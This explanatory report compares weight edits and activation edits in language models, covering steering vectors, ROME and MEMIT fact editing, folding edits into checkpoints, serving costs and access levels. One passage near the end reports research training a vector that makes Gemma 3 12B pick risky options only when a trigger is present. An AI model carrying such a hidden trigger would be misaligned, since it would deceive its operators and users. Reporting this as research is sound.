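# Editing weights or editing activations in language models: running costs, access needed and what an API customer can do

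## What are a weight edit and an activation edit?

A large language model continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. This computation uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, also called parameters, which then stay the same for every request. Developers store them in one or more files called a checkpoint. The model computes the activations, also called hidden states, from the text of each request, and they exist only while it runs.

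A weight edit is a lasting change to the stored weights. An activation edit leaves the weights alone and changes the hidden states while the model processes a request. Researchers also call these parameter editing and activation steering.

Suppose a company answers customer questions with an open-weight model, meaning one whose checkpoint anybody can download and run. The model has 8 billion parameters, and its answers are too long. A second company has the same problem with a model it can reach only through an API (application programming interface), which means it sends text to another firm's servers and gets text back. Both companies can write "be brief" in the prompt, but only the first, which runs its own model, can also change something inside it. That model has the same shape as Meta's Llama 3 8B, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes as having 32 layers and a hidden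 size of 4,096, so the hidden state of each token is a list of 4,096 numbers.

### One token through the model

Suppose the customer's question ends in "refund", and this word is a single token. The model looks the token up in a table and gets a vector of 4,096 numbers. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that all layers use and that does no processing itself. In papers, "the hidden state at layer 10" usually means the value of the stream at that point.

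Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write a transformer layer as two additions to the stream x:

- x_mid = x + Attention(x and the streams of all earlier tokens)
- x_out = x_mid + FeedForward(x_mid)

The attention block brings in information from other tokens through attention heads that work in parallel, 32 per layer in the 8-billion-parameter model. Each head multiplies the current token's vector by one matrix to get a "query", and multiplies the vectors of all tokens so far by two other matrices to get a "key" and a "value" for each token. The head then computes a weighted average of the values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match the query more closely. An output matrix, W_O, turns the results of all the heads into one vector of 4,096 numbers, which the block adds to the stream.

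The feed-forward block handles each token separately. A matrix W_in expands the 4,096 numbers to 14,336, a non-linear function g transforms each one, and a matrix W_out reduces the result to 4,096: FeedForward(x) = W_out · g(W_in · x). Llama 3 also has a gating matrix on the input side, and both blocks rescale their input, but neither detail matters much for editing.

Each layer writes into the stream through only two matrices, W_O and W_out. Across 32 layers, that makes 64 matrices with about 2.4 billion numbers, roughly 30% of the model. The other matrices in each layer, those for queries, keys and values and those on the input side of the feed-forward block, affect the stream only through these two.

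After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each of the 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, the software picks a token, and that token becomes the input for the next round. The answer ends when the software picks a special end token. To get shorter answers, the company wants hidden states that make the model wrap up sooner and give the end token a high probability earlier.

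The additive design explains why people edit where they do. Elhage and colleagues point out that information in the stream persists unless a later layer deletes it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states this view formally, with every component taking its input from the sum of the starting vector and all earlier additions. A small change to the stream at layer 10 therefore reaches all 22 layers above it.

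### Where each edit acts

A weight edit replaces a weight matrix W with W + ΔW, where ΔW has the same shape as W. This happens once, before any request arrives. The company running the model saves the new checkpoint, loads it and serves it exactly as it served the old one.

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the company's problem. In the study, Qwen3.5 27B could inspect and change its own weights. The model hit a 4,096-token limit before finishing 80.5% of its maths answers, although 96% of those it finished were correct. It averaged its hidden states at layer 8 over 20 finished answers, did the same for 20 unfinished ones, and took the direction u from one average to the other. It then replaced each of the layer's two output matrices, W, with W − 0.05 · u·uᵀ·W, which reduces their output along u by 5%.

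The edit changed the two matrices by only 0.6% and 0.1% of their norm. Accuracy rose from 22.4% to 29.6% on the practice problems, and from 57.2% to 58.3% on new problems with a limit of 16,384 tokens. The second gain is small but statistically significant, and it is the fairer test because the model had used the practice problems to find its edit. Unfinished answers counted as wrong, so finishing within the limit raised a model's score. The earlier *ThinkEdit* (Sun and Yan, 2025) had the opposite goal of correcting reasoning that was too short. It edited the output matrices of about 2% of the attention heads, or 0.1% of all parameters, and accuracy on the short answers rose by 5.44%.

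An activation edit replaces a hidden state h with h + αv, where v is a direction (a list of 4,096 numbers for the company's model) and α is a number that sets the edit's strength. The addition happens on every forward pass, which is one run of the model from the bottom layer to the top. The first pass processes the prompt and produces the first token of the answer. Each further token takes another pass, so a 300-token answer takes 300 passes. Setting α to zero immediately restores the original model.

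Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, made a vector for conciseness. They ran the same requests with and without an instruction to be brief, averaged the difference in the residual stream, and added the result at one layer and at all token positions. When asked for a movie plot about dreams, fist fighting and a superpower, the small model Phi-3 wrote 324 words without the vector, 228 at a strength of 5, 203 at 10, 81 at 20, and a single 23-word sentence at 40. Answers also got shorter with rising strength over a set of 50 prompts. But the vector is useful only within a range of strengths. A 23-word plot is too short for the request, and steered answers across their experiments occasionally repeated themselves or turned into nonsense.

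The two kinds of edit are less distinct than their definitions suggest. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) expresses a steering vector as a change to a layer's bias term, and *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) reports a weight edit whose core amounts to a constant steering vector stored in the weights.

### The main families

Fine-tuning is the most familiar weight edit. The company would collect, say, several thousand short support answers and continue training the model on them, which changes some or all of its 8 billion weights.

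LoRA (low-rank adaptation) does the same with far fewer numbers. It freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA serves as ΔW. A full ΔW for one W_out in the company's model has 58.7 million entries. A LoRA adapter of rank 16, whose thin matrices are 16 numbers wide, has about 295,000 entries. A steering vector has 4,096. The company can merge the adapter into the weights or keep it as a separate file.

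Locate-then-edit methods target individual facts. The best-known ones, ROME and MEMIT, work on feed-forward blocks in the middle layers. According to *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), they solve for the vector that such a block should output when the fact comes up. They are better suited to correcting a fact, such as the name of a company's chief executive, than to stopping a model from rambling. A task vector is a model's weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before. Developers can scale that difference, subtract it, or add it to another copy of the model.

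The simplest activation edit adds a plain steering vector, such as the fixed v in the conciseness example. Projection instead removes the part of h that lies along a unit direction u, leaving h − (u·h)u. *Steering by Influence* (2026) counts both adding and removing as activation steering. Conditional steering applies an edit only when a test succeeds. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who built the steering framework EasySteer, include such a condition in their general definition, where it can depend on the context or on the model's internal state. For example, the company might apply the conciseness edit to replies to simple billing questions but not to technical ones.

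Sparse autoencoders offer another way to edit activations. These are small, separate networks that re-express a hidden state as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. Many features correspond to something a person can name, and an operator can turn one up or down. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue that steering is a form of model adaptation. They include trained interventions such as ReFT, which learns a low-rank change to the hidden states while the model's own weights stay frozen. A method is therefore a weight edit only if it changes the model's stored weights, whether or not it involves training.

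### Prefill, decoding, the KV cache and batching

The running cost of an edit depends on how the serving engine, the software that runs a model for many simultaneous requests, organises its work. The engine handles each request in two phases. In prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens together, and every attention layer stores their keys and values in the KV cache so that later steps don't have to recompute them. In decoding, the model produces one token per step, and each step reads the whole cache and adds an entry to it.

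The two phases are limited by different parts of the GPU. According to *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026), prefill is typically compute-bound, because a long prompt alone can keep the processor fully busy, while decoding is typically memory-bound. At two bytes per weight, the company's model takes up 16 GB, and each decoding step has to read nearly all of it from memory. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, put GPU memory bandwidth at 1 to 5 terabytes per second, so reading the weights alone takes 3 to 16 milliseconds per step. With a single request, each read of the weights produces only one token, and the arithmetic units stand idle (*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, 2026).

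Engines therefore batch requests, running their decoding steps together so that one reading of the weights serves them all. With continuous batching, requests can join or leave after any step. The cache often limits how many requests fit in a batch, since unrelated requests cannot share it. Li and colleagues give its size as 2 × layers × key/value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number. The company's model has 8 key/value heads of dimension 128, because each group of four attention heads shares its keys and values, so its cache takes 128 KiB per token. Thirty-two conversations of 4,096 tokens each fill 16 GiB, about as much as the model itself. All requests in a batch use the same weights, but each has its own hidden states.

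### Three levels of access

White-box access, which the self-hosting company has, is the ability to read and change a model's weights and hidden states. Black-box access only lets the customer send and receive text. Grey-box access gives the customer something beyond text, such as token probabilities, a setting that raises or lowers the logits of chosen tokens, or a fine-tuning service, but no direct access to the weights or hidden states. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) notes that some commercial APIs, including OpenAI's, return log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens, while others return none.

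Other papers define the middle category, grey-box access, differently, mostly because they are written with auditors in mind. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), it can include a view of the activations inside the network. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for an investigator who has a deployed system's logs and prompts but no weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) matches the three levels to what the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls "appropriate" access for evaluators. Auditors mainly need to see what a system is doing. Read-only access to its hidden states can help with that, but it would not make the model's answers shorter, because that requires changing something.

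The API customer has black-box access, or grey-box access if the provider offers more than text. If the provider offers fine-tuning, the customer could request a weight edit, but the provider's software would compute and store ΔW, and the customer would never see it.

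## When do the two amount to the same change?

A weight edit and an activation edit amount to the same change if the model computes the same hidden states with either one, whatever text it receives. Some activation edits have an exact equivalent in the weights, so a company that runs its own model could store them in the checkpoint. Others have only an approximate equivalent, or none. This depends on the edit's formula, not on the trait it changes. For example, an edit of any of these kinds could shorten the model's answers.

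### Removing a direction from one matrix's output

Suppose the company has found a direction d for wordiness, so that the hidden states of rambling answers point further along d than those of short answers. It scales d to length 1. An output matrix W turns an incoming vector z into the block's output, h = Wz. Removing d from that output gives

h′ = h − d(dᵀh),

where dᵀh is the dot product of d and h, a single number for how far h points along d. Substituting Wz for h gives

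h′ = Wz − d(dᵀWz) = (W − d(dᵀW))z.

The last bracket doesn't depend on z, so the company can compute W′ = W − d(dᵀW) once, before any request arrives, and save it in place of W.

A small example has W = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], z = (1, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8):

- **Editing the activation.** Wz = (2, 1), and its component along d is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2d = (1.2, 1.6) leaves (0.8, −0.6).
- **Editing the weights.** dᵀW = (0.6, 1.4), so W′ = [[0.64, 0.16], [−0.48, −0.12]]. Multiplying W′ by z gives (0.8, −0.6).

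The two routes agree for any other z as well. For z = (2, −1), both give (1.12, −0.84).

The company can also choose the strength of the edit, a. The matrix W − a·d(dᵀW) multiplies the output's component along d by 1 − a. The edit that Fan and colleagues studied had a strength of 0.05. At a strength of 2, the component keeps its size but changes sign. One of the edits in *Keel* (2026), where AI models rewrite the weights of a vision-language model, applies this sign change to four attention heads associated with repetition. It works on the input side of the matrix, as W − 2(Wd)dᵀ, but the algebra is the same. The share of answers that ran out of tokens while repeating themselves fell from 25.0% without the edit to 13.3% at strength 1 and 7.1% at strength 2.

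*A Bias in Disguise*, by Hussamuddin Syed, analyses an even stronger case, an edit that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made to the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B. The edit has a strength of 6, so it multiplies the component by −5, but only in the part of the output that comes from 64 neurons in each of two layers.

### From one matrix to the whole residual stream

The identity covers one matrix, but the residual stream is a sum of contributions from the whole model. If the company edits only layer 10, the wordiness that earlier layers have added stays in the stream, and later layers can add more. To keep d out of the stream altogether, the company has to remove d from everything that enters the sum. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, list the matrices to edit: the token embedding table, the attention output matrices and the feed-forward output matrices.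 In the company's model, that means editing the table and 64 output matrices with the same d. If the output layers have bias vectors, the company must remove d from those too.

Editing every matrix gives the same result, only if the removal is full, as removing d from the stream after every addition. A weight edit of strength 0.05 shrinks each contribution once, to 95%. Software that shrinks the whole stream by 5% after each of the 65 additions shrinks the earliest contribution 65 times, to about 4%. A partial weight edit instead matches an activation edit of each block's output.

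In some architectures, the two edits differ even when d is removed completely. Gemma 3 normalises a block's output and multiplies each entry by its own learned factor before adding the result to the residual stream. The scaling changes the vector's direction, so an output with no component along d can regain one.

A negative strength amplifies a direction instead. Glass and colleagues amplified a direction for brevity in five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, choosing a separate strength for each layer. They used 300 prompts that called for long explanations but ended with an instruction to be brief. The mean answer length fell from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens across the five models, and from 129.6 to 76.0 for Llama 3 8B. In preliminary tests, doubling the component uniformly produced degenerate text.

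Amplification can only scale the component along d that the output already has. In the small example, z = (7, −3) gives Wz = (4, −3), which has no component along d, so no amount of amplification changes it. If the component is negative, amplification moves the output further in the wrong direction. Adding a vector αv has neither problem, because it shifts the output by the same amount whatever the output was.

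### Constant offsets need a bias

No change to W can reproduce that constant push exactly. The new matrix W′ would have to satisfy W′z = Wz + αv for every z. A matrix always maps the zero vector to the zero vector, so at z = 0 the left side is 0 and the right side is αv. The two sides are equal only if αv is zero.

Many neural-network layers avoid this difficulty because they compute Wz + b, where the bias b is a stored vector that stays the same for every input. Replacing b with b + αv adds exactly the offset the company wants. Xu and colleagues write all these edits as one formula, (W + m₁ΔW)z + (b + m₂Δb), where m₁ and m₂ set the strengths of the weight and bias changes. A plain steering vector changes only the bias term.

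Stolfo and colleagues added their conciseness vector at every token, so adding the same scaled vector, αv, as a bias on the last output matrix before that point would have the same effect. According to *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), a bias usually acts before the block's output joins the residual stream, and a steering vector acts after. This order doesn't change the sum when the added vector is constant, unless the model rescales the block's output before adding it to the stream, as Gemma 3 does.

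A constant offset can be stored in a model's biases, though not in its weight matrices. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, give a formula for storing one in a checkpoint this way, and they released an edited Llama 2 7B. Glass and colleagues write that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights", which is consistent with this because they mean weight matrices. This report counts changing a bias as a weight edit, since a bias is a stored parameter.

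To get more truthful answers, Li and colleagues shifted the outputs of selected attention heads, 48 in their main setting, by a fixed amount along directions associated with true statements. Because the output matrix W_O is linear, the shifts in each layer add one fixed vector to its output, and this vector can be stored as the bias of W_O. Standard Llama models have no bias there, so the edited checkpoint needs one added.

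In a 2024 note in the project's code repository, likenneth's *honest_llama*, Justin Ji warns that the stored version does not exactly match the original method because the two edit activations at slightly different times. The bias also acts on the prompt tokens. Ji suggests applying it only to the tokens after the prompt to stay closer to the original method.

### An offset hidden in a matrix

The zero-vector argument shows that no weight edit can match the activation edit for every possible z, but a running model produces only some of these vectors. Suppose one entry of z has nearly the same value μ at every token. The company can then add (α/μ)v to the matrix column that multiplies this entry, which shifts the output by roughly αv at every token.

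Syed found that training can arrive at this solution by itself. In thinking mode, Qwen3.5-0.8B repeats itself until it runs out of tokens, and Syed trained small sets of weights to make it finish. The model has no biases in its linear layers, and the training concentrated on columns that multiply nearly constant input entries. For one such entry in layer 2, the mean was 40 times the standard deviation, compared with 0.15 times for the layer's median entry.

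To test the explanation, Syed trained only four such columns, computed the three constant vectors they should amount to (one per layer), and added those vectors to the unedited model. The results were close but not identical:

| Measure | Unedited model | Unedited model plus vectors | Model with edited columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the edited model's token probabilities (nats per token) | 0.108 | 0.010 | 0 |
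| Same most likely token as the edited model | 93.2% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Accuracy on 96 maths problems | 11.5% | 45.8% | 42.7% |
| Problems on which it finished thinking | 1 | 57 | 69 |

Even the unedited model agrees on 93.2% of tokens, so divergence is a better measure than token agreement. The vectors remove about nine-tenths of the divergence. They also recover the accuracy, but the model finishes its thinking less often. When Syed packed all three vectors into a single column in the first layer, most of the gain disappeared, so the vectors have to be added at the right layers.

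### Rank-one changes are steering vectors with a variable strength

A rank-one weight change has the form λvkᵀ, where v and k are vectors and λ is a number. Multiplying out shows what it does:

(W + λvkᵀ)z = Wz + λ(kᵀz)v.

The change adds the steering vector v with strength λ(kᵀz), which depends on the input z. With λ = 1 and k = (0.5, 0.5), the strength is 1 for z = (1, 1), 0 for z = (1, −1), and −1 for z = (−1, −1). Removing a direction d is a special case, with v = d, k = Wᵀd and λ = −1. In Syed's edit, k selects an entry of z that hardly varies, so the strength is nearly constant.

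*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) describes a rank-1 LoRA adapter as adding one vector to the activations at some strength. A rank-16 adapter adds a combination of 16 such vectors, each with its own strength.

The strength of GPT-6 Astra's edit depends strongly on the input. The amount that the selected neurons add along the edit's direction varies by about as much as its average, and it is 40–56% larger when the model is looping than in answers it finishes.

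Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found much less variety in what their adapters added to the activations of Gemma 3 12B. The training tasks included choosing safe or risky options and working out which city a codename stood for. They trained a rank-64 adapter on one layer and recorded the vectors it added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the vectors lay along a single line, even though the adapter could have used 64 directions. They could still differ in sign and length, so the adapter need not add the same vector at every token. On a function-learning task, a single fixed vector taken from an adapter matched the adapter's performance in early layers, but its results varied more and it generalised less well.

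Meral and colleagues tested constant vectors, the same for every prompt, on image and video generators that others had improved with reinforcement learning. The vectors recovered 90.0–96.3% of the improvement in six image models. On a test of composing objects in an image, vectors made by averaging the activation changes recovered as little as 12%, while vectors fitted to the improved model's output recovered 96%. These are not language models, but the result suggests that a weight edit may have a constant equivalent even when an averaged vector fails.

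### Folding in an edit that adapts to the input

An edit can adapt to the input in more ways than this and still fit into the weights exactly. The condition is that it is affine, which means that it multiplies the hidden state x by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector: T(x) = Mx + c. If a linear layer produces x = Wz + b, then

T(x) = (MW)z + (Mb + c).

The result is another linear layer, with matrix MW and bias Mb + c. Removing a direction d corresponds to M = I − ddᵀ and c = 0, where I is the identity matrix. Adding a constant offset αv corresponds to M = I and c = αv.

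Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, use this to build steering that adapts to each token. They train a probe, a small classifier that scores how strongly a hidden state shows a trait, with the formula f(x) = xᵀPx + pᵀx + r. Here P is a symmetric matrix, p is a vector and r is a number. To strengthen the trait, they move x in the direction in which the score rises fastest, 2Px + p:

x + α(2Px + p) = (I + 2αP)x + αp.

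This edit is affine, so it can be folded into the preceding layer as W_new = (I + 2αP)W and b_new = (I + 2αP)b + αp. If the trait were formality, the edit could push a chatty sentence and a stiff one in different directions, whereas a plain steering vector would push both the same way. Zhu and Khalili also prove that, among smooth scores, only those of degree two or lower lead to an affine edit. With a deeper neural-network probe, the software has to compute the direction anew for each token.

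The folding is exact apart from rounding, but the probe is an approximation. A full P for hidden states of 4,096 numbers would have 16.8 million entries, so Zhu and Khalili build P from two thin matrices. Their main truthfulness and refusal tests use the thinnest version, rank 1.

On Llama 2 7B, the adaptive edit's combined score for truthful and informative answers was 20.4%, compared with 18.8% for a steering vector made from a difference of averages and 13.3% for one from a linear probe. Freezing the adaptive direction at its average over the training data lowered the score to 13.5%, so the gain came from adapting to the input and not from a better average direction. However, the model's prediction loss on ordinary text was higher with the adaptive edit (2.41) than with the difference of averages (2.17).

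Zhu and Khalili describe the result as a standard checkpoint that needs no special software. That holds only if the layer has a bias to store αp, and standard Llama layers have none. They acknowledge another limit, which applies to edits made after a feed-forward block. The stream at that point is x_mid + W_out·g, where g is the vector entering W_out. An affine edit there must also turn x_mid into M·x_mid, but x_mid reaches the sum without passing through a matrix that could absorb M. The company could edit all the earlier output matrices and the embedding table, but this would also change what the lower layers receive. Removing d from the entire model avoids the problem only because the change is meant to apply at every layer.

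In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) find the same obstacle when they start from training. If a block adds its output F to the stream x, a change to its output matrix might produce x + 1.5F, while scaling the stream afterwards produces 1.5x + 1.5F. In general, neither edit can reproduce the other. The weight change leaves x alone, and x is a substantial part of the stream. In the Llama model they measured, feed-forward outputs were only 40–70% of the size of the stream after each layer. They do prove a first-order equivalence, which holds for small changes, with an error that grows with the square of the change.

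Researchers nevertheless use approximate conversions in both directions. *Steer2Edit* (2026) turns steering vectors into edits of individual weight components, and *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) turns weight updates into steering vectors.

### Turning a prompt into weights

An instruction such as "be brief" also changes the hidden states of later tokens through attention. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues, 2025) converts this effect into a stored edit. It builds on an earlier result by Dherin and colleagues that is exact for a single token.

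Let a be the vector that reaches the feed-forward block when the instruction is absent, and a + δ the vector when it is present. Replace the block's first matrix W with

W + (Wδ)aᵀ/‖a‖².

This rank-one change has strength aᵀa/‖a‖² = 1 for this token, so the new matrix turns a into Wa + Wδ, which is what W would have produced from a + δ. Adding δ to the block's final bias supplies the part that would have bypassed the feed-forward matrices, so the block's output is the same as if the instruction had been there.

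The next token has a different a and a different δ, so it needs a different change. To get one lasting edit, Mazzawi and colleagues make two approximations. They average δ over many tokens and use the average as the bias. They also fit a single matrix M by least squares, so that Ma is as close as possible to Wδ over all the tokens. Gemma 3 1B, the model in their experiments, has no output bias, so for the task of storing new facts they used a further least-squares fit to put the average shift into W_out.

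They then compared the original model, with the instruction in its prompt, and the edited model without it:

| Task | Original model with instruction | Edited model without instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying three one-digit numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translating Spanish words into English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Translating French words into English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Matching countries and capitals | 79.0% | 47.6% |
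| Looking up values in a new 32-entry dictionary | 100% | 91% |

The translation figures measure similarity of meaning, and the others measure accuracy. Mazzawi and colleagues describe the translation and capital-city results together as highly comparable to full prompting, but a 31-point drop on capitals is not highly comparable. The dictionary edit also depended on the wording of the questions. When the questions were reworded, accuracy fell to 83.3% for four entries and 42.7% for 32.

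The task closest to changing an assistant's tone was rewriting rude sentences politely. The edited model's rewrites scored about the same for toxicity as the prompted model's (6.2% versus 6.7%) but were less similar to the reference rewrites (62.2 versus 68.1). The edit seems to have reproduced the prompted model's tone better than its faithfulness to the content.

### Edits with no fixed-weight form

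A matrix's output depends only on its input z, so two tokens with the same z get the same output, whichever customer sent them and wherever they appear in the text. Several useful activation edits can give different outputs for the same z.

Weight edits and activation edits differ when a change should apply to only some requests. Suppose some of a company's customers choose short answers and others choose full ones. A brevity edit made to the shared weights would shorten everyone's answers. The company could keep a second checkpoint or a separate adapter, but then the serving engine has to switch between sets of weights while it runs.

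Edits at chosen token positions have the same problem. Wang and colleagues added some of their trained vectors only to the last token before the answer, and others only to the tokens of a codename. A bias would add them to every token. The stored version of Li and colleagues' edit differs from the original for the same reason.

The LessWrong post *restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* describes a method that edits a token's activations only if their projection onto an honesty direction crosses a boundary. Editing a fixed matrix cannot reproduce this threshold, because the effect of the edit is proportional to the matrix's input. If the test uses activations from one layer and the edit applies at another, the matrix may not even receive the value being tested.

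*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) describes a trained adapter that computes a strength for each of many steering vectors, sets negative strengths to zero and keeps only the k largest. The last two steps act as a non-linear switch, so the company has to keep the adapter as a separate module instead of merging it into the weights like an ordinary LoRA adapter. The model's feed-forward blocks contain non-linear functions that could serve as switches, but the company would have to overwrite neurons already in use or change the architecture by adding new ones.

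A fixed edit can sometimes produce behaviour that depends on the situation. Wang and colleagues trained a vector to make Gemma 3 12B choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. They added the vector at the last token whether or not the trigger was there, and the model still made the distinction almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. The layers above the edit are non-linear, so they can combine a constant vector with information from the prompt. The company might therefore be able to use a single stored bias to get shorter replies to billing questions and full replies to technical ones, but it would have to test this, because no mathematical identity guarantees it.

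## What access is needed to find an edit, and to apply it?

Finding an edit and applying it can require different access to the model. A weight edit needs white-box access only until the company has saved the edited checkpoint, while an activation edit needs it for as long as the edit is in use.

Some methods need only part of white-box access, such as reading hidden states. Others also need gradients, which show how quickly a measure of the model's output changes as each number inside the model changes. To compute gradients, the software runs a backward pass after the forward pass, going from the output back through the layers, and it has to keep many activations in memory for this. A method may need several kinds of access to find an edit but only one to apply it.

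### A weight edit, step by step

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one fact at a time. Later editing methods, including MEMIT and MobiEdit, reuse much of its procedure. Suppose someone wants a model to place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle.

The first step is to find the layer to edit. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, which takes three runs per fact. In the first, the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the software saves every hidden state. In the second, the software adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely. The third run repeats the second but restores one saved state, at a single layer and token. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that state helps the model recall the fact.

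In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average across 1,000 facts. Restoring one state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6, so ROME edits a feed-forward block, at layer 18 in this model. Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues (2026), in *LOKI*, object that the tracing restored ten consecutive layers at once but credited the effect to the middle one. They also cite evidence that later layers work better in some models. Searching for the best layer requires software that can read and overwrite hidden states, but the editor can do the search once per model and reuse the layer for every fact.

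The second step computes a "key" for the subject, unrelated to the keys in attention. ROME treats the feed-forward output matrix W_out as a lookup table that turns keys into values. The software runs 20 texts that start with different random openings and end in "Space Needle", reads the vector that enters W_out at the last token of each, and averages these vectors into k\*. This step only reads hidden states. In the company's 8-billion-parameter model, k\* would have 14,336 entries.

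The third step finds the value, v\*, that W_out should return for this key. The software replaces the block's output at the subject's last token with a trial vector and measures how probable "Paris" becomes. It uses gradients to improve the vector over at most 20 steps. The quantity it minimises has two parts:

- the negative log-probability of "Paris" as the answer, averaged over several openings
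- a penalty for changing the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a", so that the model keeps its general idea of what the Space Needle is

With the weights held fixed, ROME in effect first searches for a temporary activation edit that produces the new answer. It then finds a weight change that reproduces that edit.

The last step calculates that weight change directly, with no further training:

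Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

Here W is the old W_out and Ŵ the new one. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. The matrix C is the sum of kkᵀ over a sample of keys from ordinary text (an uncentred covariance, up to scale). Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 keys computed on Wikipedia articles. According to *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026), the inverse of C shrinks the update along directions where many existing keys lie and enlarges it where few do. The edit therefore disturbs other facts as little as possible.

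The small matrix from the previous section, W = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], maps the key k\* = (1, 1) to (2, 1). If the target is v\* = (2, 3.5) and existing keys mostly lie along the first direction, with C = [[4, 0], [0, 1]], then C⁻¹k\* = (0.25, 1) and Λ = (0, 2), which gives Ŵ = [[1, 1], [0.5, 3]]. The new matrix maps k\* to v\*. It moves the output for the common key (1, 0) by only 0.5, and the output for the rare key (0, 1) by 2. If the formula ignored C, both outputs would move by 1.25.

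The editor applies this rank-one change by overwriting one matrix in the checkpoint. After that, nobody needs access to hidden states or gradients unless they want to make another edit.

### What it costs to find a weight edit

Meng and colleagues took about 2 seconds to make a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL on one NVIDIA A6000 GPU. They compared ROME with KE and MEND, which train a separate network to predict weight changes. KE and MEND took only about a tenth of a second per edit, but their networks first had to be trained for hours to days.

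MEMIT extends the approach to many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports the time it took to edit 10,000 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Finding the target vectors took about 6.5 hours and inserting them took 0.9 hours, or about 2.7 seconds per fact in total.

These figures leave out the preparation of C, which can take much longer. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that MEMIT's developers computed about 44 million keys for each edited layer. On one A6000, this takes 36 hours for GPT-J and about 40 hours for Llama 2 7B, counting all edited layers. For Llama 3 8B, the size of the company's model, Eskandar and colleagues put the preparation at roughly 56 hours on one A100. The company has to do this only once per model, but has to repeat it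 if it moves to a new one.

Most of that work is unnecessary. The formula inverts a matrix, which requires about as many independent keys as a key has entries, or 16,384 for GPT-J. Edits were worse with that minimum, but with twice as many keys, Gupta and colleagues got nearly the same results on GPT-J as with 44 million. Llama 2 7B needed about ten times its minimum for reliable edits, or 0.25% of the original number. By the same tenfold rule, the company would need about 143,000 keys per layer and could start editing within minutes. Gupta and colleagues did not test long sequences of edits, where small errors in C might matter more.

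LOKI does not collect keys, so it needs no sample of past text. It reads W_out and restricts the edit to input directions that this matrix maps to zero. The company's W_out takes in 14,336 numbers and returns 4,096, so it has at least 10,240 such directions. Eskandar and colleagues argue that these should include the directions the training text never used. But W_out may also map to zero some directions that ordinary text does use, and an edit there could disturb other facts. The evidence that LOKI protects old knowledge therefore comes mainly from its experiments. LOKI still uses gradients to insert the new fact.

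### Finding a weight edit without gradients

Gradients make finding an edit much more demanding than running the model. In *MobiEdit*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) set out to store personal facts, such as a user's address, in a model on the user's phone. They found that a ROME edit to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct used 46 GB of memory, while phones typically have 16 GB or less. Phones also run such models efficiently on a neural processing unit (NPU), which is built for forward passes and often doesn't support the operations in the backward pass that computes gradients.

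MobiEdit keeps ROME's key and its rank-one update but searches for the value v using forward passes alone. The software picks a random direction u, runs the model with v + μu and with v − μu, where μ is a small number, and compares the two losses L. The estimated gradient is

[L(v + μu) − L(v − μu)] / 2μ · u,

averaged over several random directions. If moving along u lowers the loss, the next v moves that way. The software still has to insert trial vectors into the hidden states, but it only needs the loss in return.

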